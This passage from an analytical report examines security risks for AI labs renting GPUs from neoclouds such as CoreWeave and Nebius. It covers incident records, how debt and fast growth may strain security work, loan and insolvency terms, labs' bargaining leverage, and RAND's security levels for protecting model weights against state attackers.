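| NEAR AI, November | A flaw in SGLang | Inference software |
| Rackspace Spot, November | Login credentials | Stolen credentials |

Stolen credentials are the most common known cause of the recorded incidents. None of the incidents with a known cause involved Nvidia's container toolkit, InfiniBand keys or altered firmware, although SemiAnalysis's testers found weaknesses involving the toolkit and the keys at several GPU clouds.

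One explanation is that such flaws are rarely worth the effort when a password is enough to get in. The record also depends on who the attackers were. Criminals looking for AI keys take whatever they can sell fastest, and their victims notice when the bill arrives. A state that wanted a lab's weights could take a slower route and would have no reason to run up charges. The 2026 record is therefore a good guide to common attacks but a poor guide to the theft of weights by a state, which would matter most to a frontier lab.

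### Two break-ins at Microsoft

Hyperscalers have lost credentials too, with wider consequences. In 2023 a China-linked group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let the group forge tokens for business and government email as well. The group read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations.

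The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to study major breaches, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft still didn't know then how the group had obtained the key.

The later break-in, which Microsoft reported to investors in January 2024, began when hackers linked to Russia guessed the password to an old test account that had no second login step. They used that account to reach the email of senior leaders. Microsoft noticed the break-in after about seven weeks.

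Neither case involved rented GPUs or model weights, but both show that a hyperscaler's security chips can't protect customers from a failure in its login system. Storm-0558's key worked across many customers, which is a danger of any large shared service. A neocloud's login system serves fewer customers, but if they include several frontier labs, one stolen key could still do great damage.

### Why counting incidents misleads

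A simple count would show Microsoft with two famous break-ins and CoreWeave with none. It would be wrong to conclude that CoreWeave is safer.

Microsoft has run a cloud for much longer than the neoclouds have. If break-ins at a neocloud occur at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in five years is *e* to the power of −5*r*. That chance is still 5% when *r* is 0.6, so five years without a break-in can't rule out, with 95% confidence, an average of one every 20 months. If only half of all break-ins become public, five years without a public one can't rule out an average of one every 10 months.

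Fast growth makes a clean record even weaker evidence of security. If a neocloud doubles its servers every year for five years, the last year accounts for 16/31 of its total server time, or 52%. Intrusions during that year might not have been found yet.

Incident counts also depend on the number of customers. Many of the LLMjacking cases began with a key that the customer had lost, and a cloud with millions of customers will have more of these cases even if its own systems are sound. A fair count would exclude them or divide them by the number of customers. That correction isn't enough for rare failures in a provider's central systems, such as a stolen signing key, because the number of people affected then matters more than the number of incidents.

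Providers can report only what they or others detect. Rackspace learned of its intruder from a customer. Northflank, another company on Wiz's list, asked its customers to replace all their credentials after Wiz alerted it. Even Microsoft learned of Storm-0558 from the US State Department, which had noticed something odd in its own logs. A provider with poor logs and few expert customers could therefore have the fewest reported incidents.

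Early reports are also often incomplete. Uber's first notices gave figures for three states, which add up to 7,870 drivers, about 5% of the later total. CNA's October 30 report on Cursor's extension doesn't mention Fireworks. Anyone counting incidents that day would have attributed this one to Cursor alone, and the unnamed cloud behind the second Fireworks break-in may still be missing from counts.

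What becomes public depends heavily on what the law requires companies to disclose. Uber had to notify drivers and state authorities because the thief took personal data. American breach-notification laws cover personal data such as names and licence numbers, but not model weights. If the intruder at Fireworks had taken only incomplete models, those laws would not have required public notice, and the customers whose models were stolen might have preferred to keep quiet.

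## How fast growth and debt affect security work

Security debt is security work that a company puts off so it can deliver sooner. The risk grows until the company does that work. Neoclouds could easily build up a lot of security debt, because customers are waiting for GPUs and lenders expect to be repaid on time.

### Growth and borrowing at the four companies

Outsiders have only scattered figures for Lambda and Crusoe, which are private.

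| | CoreWeave | Nebius | Lambda | Crusoe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.66 billion in Q3 2026, up 168% in a year | $981 million in Q3 2026, up 571% | Over $1.5 billion projected for 2026 | No public accounts |
| Net loss in Q3 2026 | $709 million | $37.5 million | No public accounts | No public accounts |
| Sites and power | 43 data centres at the end of 2025; over 1.7 GW active, over 4.6 GW contracted | 4 GW contracted | A dozen data centres in January 2026 | 1 GW operating, over 6 GW contracted |
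| Capital spending planned for 2026 | $37–39 billion | About $27 billion | No public accounts | No public accounts |
| Debt | About $47 billion at the end of September | Raised $5.75 billion in Q3 | No public accounts | No public accounts |

CoreWeave reported net interest costs of $846 million for the third quarter, four times its operating income. Its debt was $35.6 billion at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), and grew by about $11 billion over the next three months. Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026) reports capital spending of $23.6 billion in the first nine months of the year, against $5.6 billion in cash from operations. CoreWeave therefore can't keep building at this pace without outside money.

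Nebius spent $7.3 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026, according to ABC Money's *Nebius Q3 2026 earnings beat forecasts, shares still fall 9%* (2026). It plans to spend $40–45 billion in 2027, according to Infobae's *Nebius eleva un 12% el beneficio hasta septiembre* (2026). About $325 million of the quarter's revenue won't recur, and without it revenue would have risen by about 350%.

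### The fall in CoreWeave's bonds

In June 2026, CoreWeave sold bonds due in 2032. On October 14 they fell below 80 cents on the dollar, which investors widely treat as a sign of financial strain. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV Stock Flashes Red Again* reports that CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% the same day and that its chief executive, Michael Intrator, called the reaction "irrational" in a memo to staff. The bonds yielded 9.675% when issued and 15% that week, according to CNA's *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout*.

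Investors were also reacting to a forecast from the research firm Gartner that over 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030. IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026) explains that owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn a 12% return, but Gartner expects at most $3.6 trillion. Unlike hyperscalers, neoclouds can't cover a shortfall from other businesses.

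The 80% includes companies that merge or are bought (Asianet Newsable's *Gartner Warns $3.5 Trillion AI Investments In Jeopardy*), so it isn't a forecast that 80% will go bankrupt. In June, Gartner had predicted that neoclouds would take 20% of the AI cloud market by 2030 (IT-Online's *Neocloud providers becoming a force in AI cloud market* (2026)). Both forecasts could come true if a few large neoclouds survive.

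Gartner also says computing capacity already exceeds demand. That is hard to reconcile with CoreWeave's prices, which rose by 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026).

The rebound lasted about two weeks. On November 24 the 2032 bonds fell to a record low of 74.9 cents on the dollar, according to *CoreWeave Aktie*, an article on the German site aktiencheck.de. The next day the shares fell below their $40 IPO price, according to Investing.com's *CoreWeave-Aktie*.

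In mid-October, insurance against a CoreWeave default cost 11.3% of the insured sum per year. If bondholders recovered 40% after a default, a common assumption, that price would imply a 61% chance of default within five years (1 − *e*^(−5 × 0.113 ÷ 0.6)). The real chance is probably lower, because sellers of such insurance charge extra for taking the risk. Bettors on Polymarket, a prediction market, put the chance of bankruptcy by 2029 at 28%.

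### Deadlines and contractors

In the one documented case of a delivery deadline affecting security, an unnamed provider rushed to hand over an InfiniBand cluster before it had finished setting up the security controls. The claim that deadlines affect security at other neoclouds is an inference from their incentives.

Neoclouds have strong incentives to deliver clusters quickly. CoreWeave raised the low end of its 2026 spending forecast because it expects to deliver equipment sooner than planned. Its filed contracts let some customers recover prepaid fees after certain long delays, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave: Meta's Name on the Loan* (2026), an investment newsletter. A customer will notice a late cluster immediately but may never notice a missing management key, so an engineer short of time will be tempted to leave the key until later.

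Contractor delays can tighten the schedule. CoreWeave's November 2025 delay was one case, and Nebius now expects some third-party capacity in the first half of 2027 instead of 2026. If a neocloud allows six weeks to prepare a cluster and receives the building four weeks late, it has two weeks to do the work unless the customer accepts a later date, as CoreWeave's customer did. There is no public evidence that these delays caused security faults.

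Nebius has also begun to use what it calls an asset-light model. Partners pay for the computing capacity and Nebius supplies the design and the cloud platform, according to Zacks' *NBIS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates on AI Cloud Growth, Asset-Light Gains* (2026). This lets Nebius grow with less debt, but a lab using such a site would need to find out who owns the servers and whose staff have physical access to them.

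### The cost of taking GPUs offline

A provider loses income when it takes GPUs offline to install an update. The following example rests on three assumptions:

- The provider takes 16,000 GPUs out of service at once.
- The update takes four hours.
- Each GPU would otherwise have earned $2.50 an hour.

The provider forgoes $160,000 in revenue (16,000 GPUs × 4 hours × $2.50 per GPU-hour). If it did this every month, it would lose $1.92 million a year, about 0.5% of the $350 million the cluster could earn running without a break. CoreWeave as a whole took in $160,000 about every six minutes in the third quarter.

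The cost of an update rises with GPU rents. Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reports that rents for CoreWeave's older GPUs rose 30% to 50% in one quarter. At $3.50 an hour, the same update would cost $224,000. If the customer's training job also lost an hour of work since its last checkpoint, repeating that hour would use another $40,000 of GPU time at the original price.

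These sums alone seem too small to explain why most of the neoclouds that SemiAnalysis tested patch monthly or less often. The customer's schedule may matter more. A large training run usually needs all its servers at once, so the lab may refuse to stop it, and a provider without spare GPUs can't move the job elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Intrator described CoreWeave's capacity as sold out. In November he said CoreWeave could sell all its capacity but was holding some back. That reserve was presumably for future customers, but a similar one could also let a provider patch servers in batches.

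The slow patching is documented. Nobody outside the companies has shown whether lost income, customers' refusals or a lack of engineers causes it.

### When machines outnumber the people who secure them

Suppose a neocloud's machine count doubles every year, its security staff grows by half, and each machine needs the same amount of security work. The number of machines per engineer then rises by a third each year, so a team that starts with 1,000 machines per engineer has about 2,370 after three years. To keep each engineer's workload constant, automation would have to cut the work per machine by a quarter every year.

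A program that checks firmware on 1,000 identical servers can check it on 2,000 with little extra effort, but investigating a suspicious login or reviewing the guards at a new landlord's data center is harder to automate.

Outsiders can only infer whether security staffing lags behind growth in machines, because staff numbers are not published. Nebius's accounts give a rough indication. In the third quarter, depreciation, which broadly follows the value of the equipment in use, was 3.6 times the figure a year earlier. Spending on product development and spending on sales and administration were each 2.6 times as high. The value of equipment per dollar spent on development therefore rose by a little over a third, much as in the example.

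The comparison is crude, partly because newer GPUs cost more than older ones, so depreciation can grow faster than the number of machines. Nebius also doesn't say where it records its security team's pay, and that team may have grown faster than the rest of the company.

### Systems that come with an acquisition

CoreWeave has told investors that it bought companies with weak security, which is a source of security debt. It hasn't linked any of those companies to a break-in.

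The closest research is on hospitals. Nan Clement's *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals* (2023) covers American hospital mergers between 2010 and 2022. Merging hospitals had about a 6% chance of a data breach in the two years around the date their merger closed, compared with about 3% outside that period. Because every hospital in the comparison merged at some point, the difference probably doesn't just reflect the kind of hospital that merges.

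Neoclouds face some of the same difficulties, such as joining two sets of user accounts while staff are busy with the merger. But hospitals often run old software and must report breaches of patient data, so the risk may not double when a neocloud buys a software company. If Gartner is right about consolidation, labs will also see their own providers bought, with another company's staff and systems taking over.

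### Does debt itself reduce security work?

A company must pay its lenders before its shareholders. When it is close to default, much of the benefit of preventing a breach goes to the lenders, because prevention makes them more likely to be repaid. Shareholders then have less reason to pay for prevention, especially if the breach may never happen. Economists call this problem debt overhang.

Research on workplace injuries supports the idea that debt can weaken security work. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) compared injury rates at American workplaces with the finances of the companies that owned them. Injury rates rose with debt and after drops in cash flow, and fell when companies received extra cash. Security is similar in that a company can save money now by cutting it and may not suffer for years.

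Attackers choose their victims. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms*, found that successful attacks were more common at better-known and more highly valued companies. Simply comparing attack rates at richer and poorer companies could therefore make weak finances look protective, because poorer companies attract fewer attackers. A neocloud with a frontier lab's weights would attract attackers even if its finances were poor.

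No public evidence shows that any of the four neoclouds has cut its security budget because of debt. CoreWeave has borrowed heavily, yet its clusters met all the criteria in SemiAnalysis's tests. However, SemiAnalysis tested between April and July 2026, before the bonds collapsed, and a company may behave differently once it can no longer borrow easily.

CoreWeave's new loans could make central security work harder to fund. The company has ruled out more unsecured borrowing at current yields through 2027 and prefers loans for specific customers' equipment. Such a loan can pay for GPUs, but CoreWeave will probably need other money to pay staff who protect the whole company.

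### How a GPU-backed loan works

CoreWeave's loans of this kind are called delayed draw term loans, because the borrower takes the money in stages as it buys equipment. They work roughly like this:

1. CoreWeave signs a contract to provide computing power to a customer.
2. A separate company, which CoreWeave sets up for the purpose, borrows the money for the GPUs. It pledges the GPUs and the income from the contract to the lenders.
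3. The customer's payments cover the interest and gradually repay the loan, and the remaining cash can go to CoreWeave.
4. If the payments stop, the lenders can claim the GPUs.

The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta* describes a six-year loan for GPUs in Dalton, Georgia. Cape Fear Advisors puts the expected yield at 7% to 7.5%, less than half the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds. Lenders accept the lower yield because they have collateral and Meta is far more likely to pay its bills than CoreWeave.

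*The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes a $2.6 billion loan that runs for about five years, while the customers' contracts last about three years on average. To repay the rest, CoreWeave will have to renew those contracts or rent the same GPUs to somebody else. If it rents them to new customers, every week the servers sit idle during the handover would make repayment harder, which would discourage thorough firmware checks.

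Several of the loans also contain a cash trap. If CoreWeave breaches a customer contract seriously enough for the customer to terminate it, the cash from that deal stays with the lenders. In one loan, CoreWeave's bankruptcy has the same effect. A security failure could therefore cut off money from CoreWeave just when it needed to investigate the intrusion. CoreWeave has not disclosed that any cash trap has been triggered so far.

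Judging by its accounts, CoreWeave is not about to default. Globes' *הימורים על פשיטת רגל* reports that CoreWeave has nearly $11 billion of debt due in 2027, but that it had $5.7 billion in unused credit and was meeting all its lenders' financial conditions at the end of September. Management expects existing sources of money to cover the company's obligations for the next year.

### What insolvency could mean for a lab

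No neocloud of CoreWeave's size seems to have gone through insolvency, so we have to infer the consequences from the loan terms and American bankruptcy law. A bankrupt company can often keep operating while a court stops creditors from seizing its property. But the separate company that owns the GPUs might not be part of the bankruptcy case, and its lenders could then seize the GPUs sooner. Nebius's parent company is Dutch, so different rules could apply to it.

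| | The provider keeps operating under court protection | Lenders or a buyer take over the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Disks | Stay in place with the lab's data on them | May leave with any data that nobody has erased |
| Firmware and BMCs | The provider keeps its access but may put off updates | A new operator needs the passwords, and former staff may still know them |
| Staff | Engineers with better offers leave | People the lab has never vetted get access |
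| Training job | Probably continues, because the lab's payments help to repay the loan | Stops if anyone cuts off the power, the network or the control plane |

The GPUs may belong to one company and the building to a landlord, while CoreWeave owns the control plane and its engineers run all of it. Lenders would normally prefer to keep a paying customer, because GPUs they removed would lose value quickly and bring in no income. A bankrupt provider can, however, ask the court to let it drop a contract that loses money. A lab with a long contract that is profitable for the provider is therefore less likely to be cut off than one whose contract loses the provider money.

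If its provider went bankrupt, a lab would still own its weights but not the disks that hold them. American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of consumers' personal information but has no similar rule for model weights. A lab could ask for a contract, signed by the provider and its lenders, that lets it erase the disks before anyone removes them. It should also keep a recent checkpoint with another provider. A lab that has paid in advance for computing it never receives may have to wait with other creditors for a refund.

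A neocloud's staff may become a security risk long before the company goes bankrupt. CoreWeave's shares lost 72% between their high in May and November 25, so employees paid partly in shares lost much of the value of that pay. Some may leave, and those who stay may be easier for a spy to bribe. This too is an inference, but a lab could reasonably ask how many engineers with access to its cluster have left since the summer.

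*How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2013) found that US airlines' service got worse in financial distress, with more mishandled baggage, and improved again in bankruptcy. If neoclouds behave similarly, a lab could be in more danger in the months before its provider files for bankruptcy than during the court case. Baggage handling is only loosely comparable to security work, though, and a neocloud that loses its engineers in those months may not recover as an airline does.

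### Why the pressure may be weaker than it looks

Customers now pay for much of the growth in advance. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results. At Nebius, more than 90% of the contract value signed in the third quarter included prepayments, according to Zacks, and these covered more than the full cost of the related equipment, up from 50–60% a quarter earlier. Nebius also had $7.4 billion in cash. A company in that position can afford more security engineers, although customers who have paid in advance will want their GPUs on time.

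Large customers can insist on security controls as well as deadlines. Microsoft provided about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*, an unofficial guide, so CoreWeave could hardly refuse a reasonable security demand from Microsoft. The same controls can protect smaller customers if CoreWeave applies them to its whole platform.

New equipment also helps security. It has had no earlier tenants, and one tested firmware image can run on thousands of identical machines, while an older cloud may have to support many generations of hardware. The advantage of uniformity will shrink as fleets age, because high rents for older GPUs give neoclouds a reason to keep them running alongside new ones.

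A breach would also cost a neocloud more than it costs most companies. Kamiya and colleagues found that when attackers stole consumers' financial information, the victim's shares fell by only about 1% on average. At CoreWeave, a breach that drove away one large customer could remove the income that repays a multibillion-dollar loan. Lenders therefore have a reason to ask about security before they lend, and unlike most customers, they can make their funding conditional on the answer.

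## How far AI labs depend on neoclouds and can dictate security terms

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the computers they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic relied mostly on Amazon and Google in 2025, then added CoreWeave and SpaceX in 2026. The security terms a lab can get from a neocloud depend on where else the lab could rent and how much the neocloud needs its business.

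### The main contracts

| Customer | Provider | Reported value | Length, capacity and site |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | About $22.4 billion by September 2025 | Several contracts, extended since |
| Anthropic | Fluidstack | $50 billion | Sites in Texas and New York, built for Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Lambda | $44 billion | A data centre in Texas |
| Anthropic | CoreWeave | $6.8 billion | Several years |
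| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029; the first part covered over 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts |
| Meta | CoreWeave | Up to $14.2 billion, agreed in September 2025 | To the end of 2031 |
| Meta | Nebius | About $3 billion, agreed in November 2025 | Five years |
| Microsoft | Nebius | About $17.4 billion, agreed in September 2025 | To 2031; dedicated capacity in New Jersey |

The 2025 figures come from the providers' announcements, such as Nebius (2025) on its contract with Meta, and exclude any later extensions. The Straits Times reported the Lambda deal. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that CoreWeave's deal with Anthropic appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its SEC filings, so outsiders can't look up the terms there.

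Anthropic depends on SpaceX the way labs depend on neoclouds, though SpaceX isn't one because renting out GPUs isn't its main business. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is about four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue at its second-quarter pace. Google also rents from SpaceX, according to Asianet Newsable.

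The Fluidstack sites are the clearest case of a neocloud building for a single lab. Liberal.gr's *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic described them as designed to run its workloads efficiently, without mentioning security as a reason. A dedicated site removes other tenants from the network. But Fluidstack also works with Meta and the French lab Mistral, so the same staff and management software may serve several competing labs.

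### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch released its ownership data in April 2026, which The Daily Upside's *Neocloud Competition Heats Up As Nebius’ Market Value Rivals Coreweave’s* mistakenly gives as the date of the 71% figure. Epoch converts different chips to a common unit by their theoretical speed, and warns that its estimate doesn't capture every owner.

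Neoclouds, Chinese companies, xAI and everyone else share the 29% of the world's AI computing power that the five big companies don't own. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20% to 30% of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. That is roughly the whole 29%, and neoclouds own only part of it, so the three labs could not all have moved to neoclouds.

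Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the five companies also use chips they don't own. A GPU that CoreWeave rents to Microsoft counts as CoreWeave's, although a lab can use it only if Microsoft makes it available. The 71% figure therefore understates how much of the supply these companies control.

A lab that refuses to use neoclouds has few other sellers. Meta had no cloud business when Epoch made its estimate, though Mark Zuckerberg has said it could start one. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop models that compete with their tenants'. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute". Most neoclouds don't have this conflict, which is one reason for a lab to accept their weaker security record. SpaceX is an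 exception because its model Grok competes with Anthropic's Claude.

### What each side can threaten

A provider's backlog is the revenue that customers have committed to but the provider hasn't yet earned. CoreWeave's backlog was $132.5 billion at the end of September 2026. OpenAI's $22.4 billion in contracts would be 17% of that, and Anthropic's $6.8 billion about 5%. Microsoft's $17.4 billion would be 45% of Nebius's $38.7 billion backlog. These shares are rough because the providers have already earned part of the older contracts and some customers have ordered more. Still, they suggest that Microsoft could insist on almost any reasonable change at Nebius, while Anthropic would have a harder time at CoreWeave.

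The lab has the most leverage before it signs. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, says in CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026) that "customer contracts come first, and investment follows." CoreWeave borrows against those contracts, so without the lab's signature it may not be able to buy the GPUs. Once the lab has signed and paid in advance, it has much less leverage, so any security requirement it cares about should be in the original contract, with a right to terminate if the provider fails to meet it. CoreWeave would take that right seriously because, under several of its loans, the deal's cash would stay with the lenders if the contract were terminated for a serious breach.

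Large customers do get neoclouds to make changes. IREN, a neocloud that serves Microsoft, delayed the opening of new capacity from the end of 2026 to January 2027, and possibly to late February. Asianet Newsable attributes the delay partly to a customer's request for a design change, but doesn't name the customer or say whether the change involved security. A lab that asks for separate cages or a separate management network after construction has begun may likewise have to wait weeks longer for its GPUs.

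Providers' main advantage is having other buyers, such as the customers already waiting for CoreWeave's capacity. Nebius' customers agreed to longer contracts at higher prices and paid more in advance, according to CNA's *Nebius beats quarterly revenue estimates on strong AI demand* (2026). Zacks reports that Nebius' average price per GPU-hour rose more than 20% in one quarter. CoreWeave also has a $6.3 billion agreement under which Nvidia can buy capacity that other customers don't want, so losing a demanding customer is less of a risk.

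Labs can't get enough GPUs. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

These figures show that sellers had more bargaining power than buyers on price and contract length in late 2026, but not whether labs also had to give up security terms. A provider might gladly offer a separate management network or an approval step for staff logins, because these cost little compared with a discount on a contract worth billions. It would have more reason to resist demands that tie up scarce capacity, such as several days of firmware checks on every replacement server.

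### What it costs to leave

Moving a model is easy, since a terabyte of weights takes about 80 seconds to copy over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. Ten petabytes of training data would take a little over nine days at the same speed, which is inconvenient but manageable.

Anthropic links its recent results to computing capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, so a lab that discovers a serious security fault at its neocloud may wait more than a year for a replacement cluster of the same size. It may also have to keep paying for the old one. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters estimate, based on an earlier confidential prospectus, that about 80% of Anthropic's planned spending on computing was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

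A lab that can use several kinds of chip has more computing providers to choose from. Anthropic has built software that spreads its work across Amazon's and Google's chips and Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). Epoch reports that OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips. OpenAI could probably move between neoclouds without rewriting much software, but switching to Google's chips would take more work.

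A short notice period helps a lab less when the host can use it too. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, as first disclosed, allowed either side to leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could leave after a security failure, but SpaceX, a competitor, could also cut off its access to hundreds of thousands of GPUs in three months. The companies have since amended some of their agreements, so the clause may have changed.

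Delivery delays further weaken the customer's bargaining position. At Nebius' New Jersey site, the switch from temporary to permanent power delayed deliveries to Microsoft. Nebius expects to deliver more than half of the contracted capacity by the end of 2026 and the rest in the second quarter of 2027. ServerNews reports that the affected customers' contracts remain in force. A customer that has waited months for a cluster will find it hard to reject it on delivery over a misconfigured BMC network.

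Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence on suppliers that compete with it. Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, partners provide land, power and data centre operations, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. Lease payments under this plan come to $125.2 billion over five years. The arrangement should give Anthropic more say over how its servers are set up, but other companies' employees will still work in the buildings.

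### When a hyperscaler rents on a lab's behalf

In June 2025 Reuters reported that Google would rent capacity from CoreWeave and sell it to OpenAI. Google is far larger than OpenAI and knows how to inspect a data centre, so OpenAI may get better terms this way than it could have negotiated itself. But OpenAI's contract for that capacity would be with Google, so it would need Google's help to hold CoreWeave to those terms.

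The lab may also get less of the hyperscaler's own security than it expects. Google's Titan chip controls how Google's servers start, but a server that CoreWeave bought from a manufacturer presumably doesn't have one. A lab that chose Google because of Titan should ask which of the servers it rents have the chip.

News of a break-in takes longer to reach a lab that rents a neocloud's servers through a hyperscaler. If the neocloud has 72 hours to tell the hyperscaler, and the hyperscaler then has 72 hours to tell the lab, the lab may not hear for six days. The lab can ask the hyperscaler to name every company that operates the servers the lab uses and to arrange for the neocloud to notify the lab directly.

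### What large labs reportedly obtain

Frontier labs get the best security terms that Nanos and colleagues describe: bare-metal servers, zero-trust rules and, usually, read-only access for the operator. Security chiefs at newer labs now join negotiations with providers, because each new provider brings subcontractors that need checking.

This account rests mainly on SemiAnalysis. The firm interviews both customers and providers, so it is well placed to know, but Nanos and colleagues name no lab and quote no contract to support these claims. They also don't make clear whether the operator may read the lab's systems or only the provider's own. This matters because read access to the disk that holds the model weights is enough to steal them, while access to a server's temperature and error counts exposes little.

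CoreWeave's own documents support parts of the account, including the use of physical servers, customer approval for privileged access and, under some contracts, prompt incident reports. They don't show what security terms OpenAI or Anthropic obtained. A lab has good reason not to publish its terms, because knowing which of the provider's employees can log in would help an attacker.

### What Databricks and Nebius said

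In November 2026, Databricks co-founder Patrick Wendell publicly complained about physical data centre security and tenant isolation at "top" neoclouds. Only one provider isolated tenants well enough for him to consider it for customers' workloads. Databricks, which runs data and AI software for other companies, is a large buyer but not a frontier lab.

Nebius told shareholders in a November 12 letter that Databricks had chosen its cloud "following a rigorous evaluation" and that this showed Nebius could support demanding AI research and development. Zacks describes the agreement as multiyear.

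Nebius may not be the one neocloud Wendell would consider, since he was writing about customers' workloads and Nebius was writing about research. Nebius also doesn't say whether the evaluation covered isolation or focused mostly on speed and price.

Wendell's remark supports SemiAnalysis's complaints about isolation. He is a buyer and doesn't sell ratings of GPU clouds, although Databricks competes for some of the same AI customers. The remark also suggests that Databricks could turn providers down. Databricks already runs its service on the large clouds, so it doesn't have to accept a neocloud's terms to stay in business. A lab that needs 100,000 GPUs by spring can't be as selective.

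### What reaches smaller tenants

A large customer's security demands help other tenants when the provider responds by changing its whole platform. If Microsoft persuades a neocloud to cut the connection between servers and their BMCs, the neocloud will probably do so everywhere, because one configuration is easier to maintain than two. For the same reason, it would probably extend zero-trust mode on network cards and automatic firmware checks to all tenants.

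Other concessions, such as a dedicated building, the right to inspect the site or a deadline for incident reports, help the lab that negotiated them but not a start-up using the same neocloud. Even a better platform can take years to reach every customer. CoreWeave replaced the shared design of CoreWeave Classic years ago, but some customers could still use the old platform in late 2026.

SemiAnalysis's tests give a reason not to assume that any better security a provider gives its largest customers also reaches its other customers. At some of the providers that gave it clusters to test, the firm found shared nodes, old software or a key that gave the provider root access to every server. Some of these providers may have given their largest customers better security, but the published results don't show this.

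A small tenant has almost no bargaining power alone. A start-up that rents 64 GPUs at $2.50 an hour for a year pays about $1.4 million, roughly what CoreWeave took in every 51 minutes in the third quarter. If 20 universities with the same needs negotiated together, their $28 million a year would still be only about 0.2% of CoreWeave's revenue. But at a neocloud with $100 million in revenue, they would account for more than a quarter of sales and could ask for substantial concessions.

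A university or start-up can also ask for protections the provider has already built for another tenant, such as private nodes, a separate virtual network or customer-held encryption keys. Providing them again may cost almost nothing. The provider is less likely to agree to a special audit or to rewrite its standard contract.

Small customers can also leave more easily. Sixty-four GPUs are much easier to find than 100,000, even in a tight market, and a hyperscaler may have them, though at a higher price. A start-up that keeps its contracts short and its software portable can move within days if a provider won't fix a fault. However, short contracts cost more per hour, and the start-up may have trouble finding GPUs if shortages get worse.

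## Whether training on a neocloud can protect weights against states and other strong attackers

How much security a lab should demand depends on whom it wants to keep out. The usual scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. It sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and gives each class a security level, from SL1 to SL5, describing what a system would need to stop it.

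| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders | Restricted access to the weights, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
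| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network, eight layers |

A layer counts as independent if it should still hold after all the others have failed.

To build the scale, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each one. It placed each defensive measure at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it guards against. Eight methods are probably out of reach for the first three classes but not for states.

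The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels are estimates, and RAND doesn't offer them as a certification standard.

If the estimates are roughly right, a neocloud that reaches SL3 still isn't safe from states. RAND estimates that leading states can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, so they can try again after failing. If a state attacks a cluster four times a year during a five-year lease, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%.

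### Later standards and the labs' own rules

The most detailed successor is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) of the SL5 Task Force. This non-profit, founded in March 2025, wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It covers only what a lab has to plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

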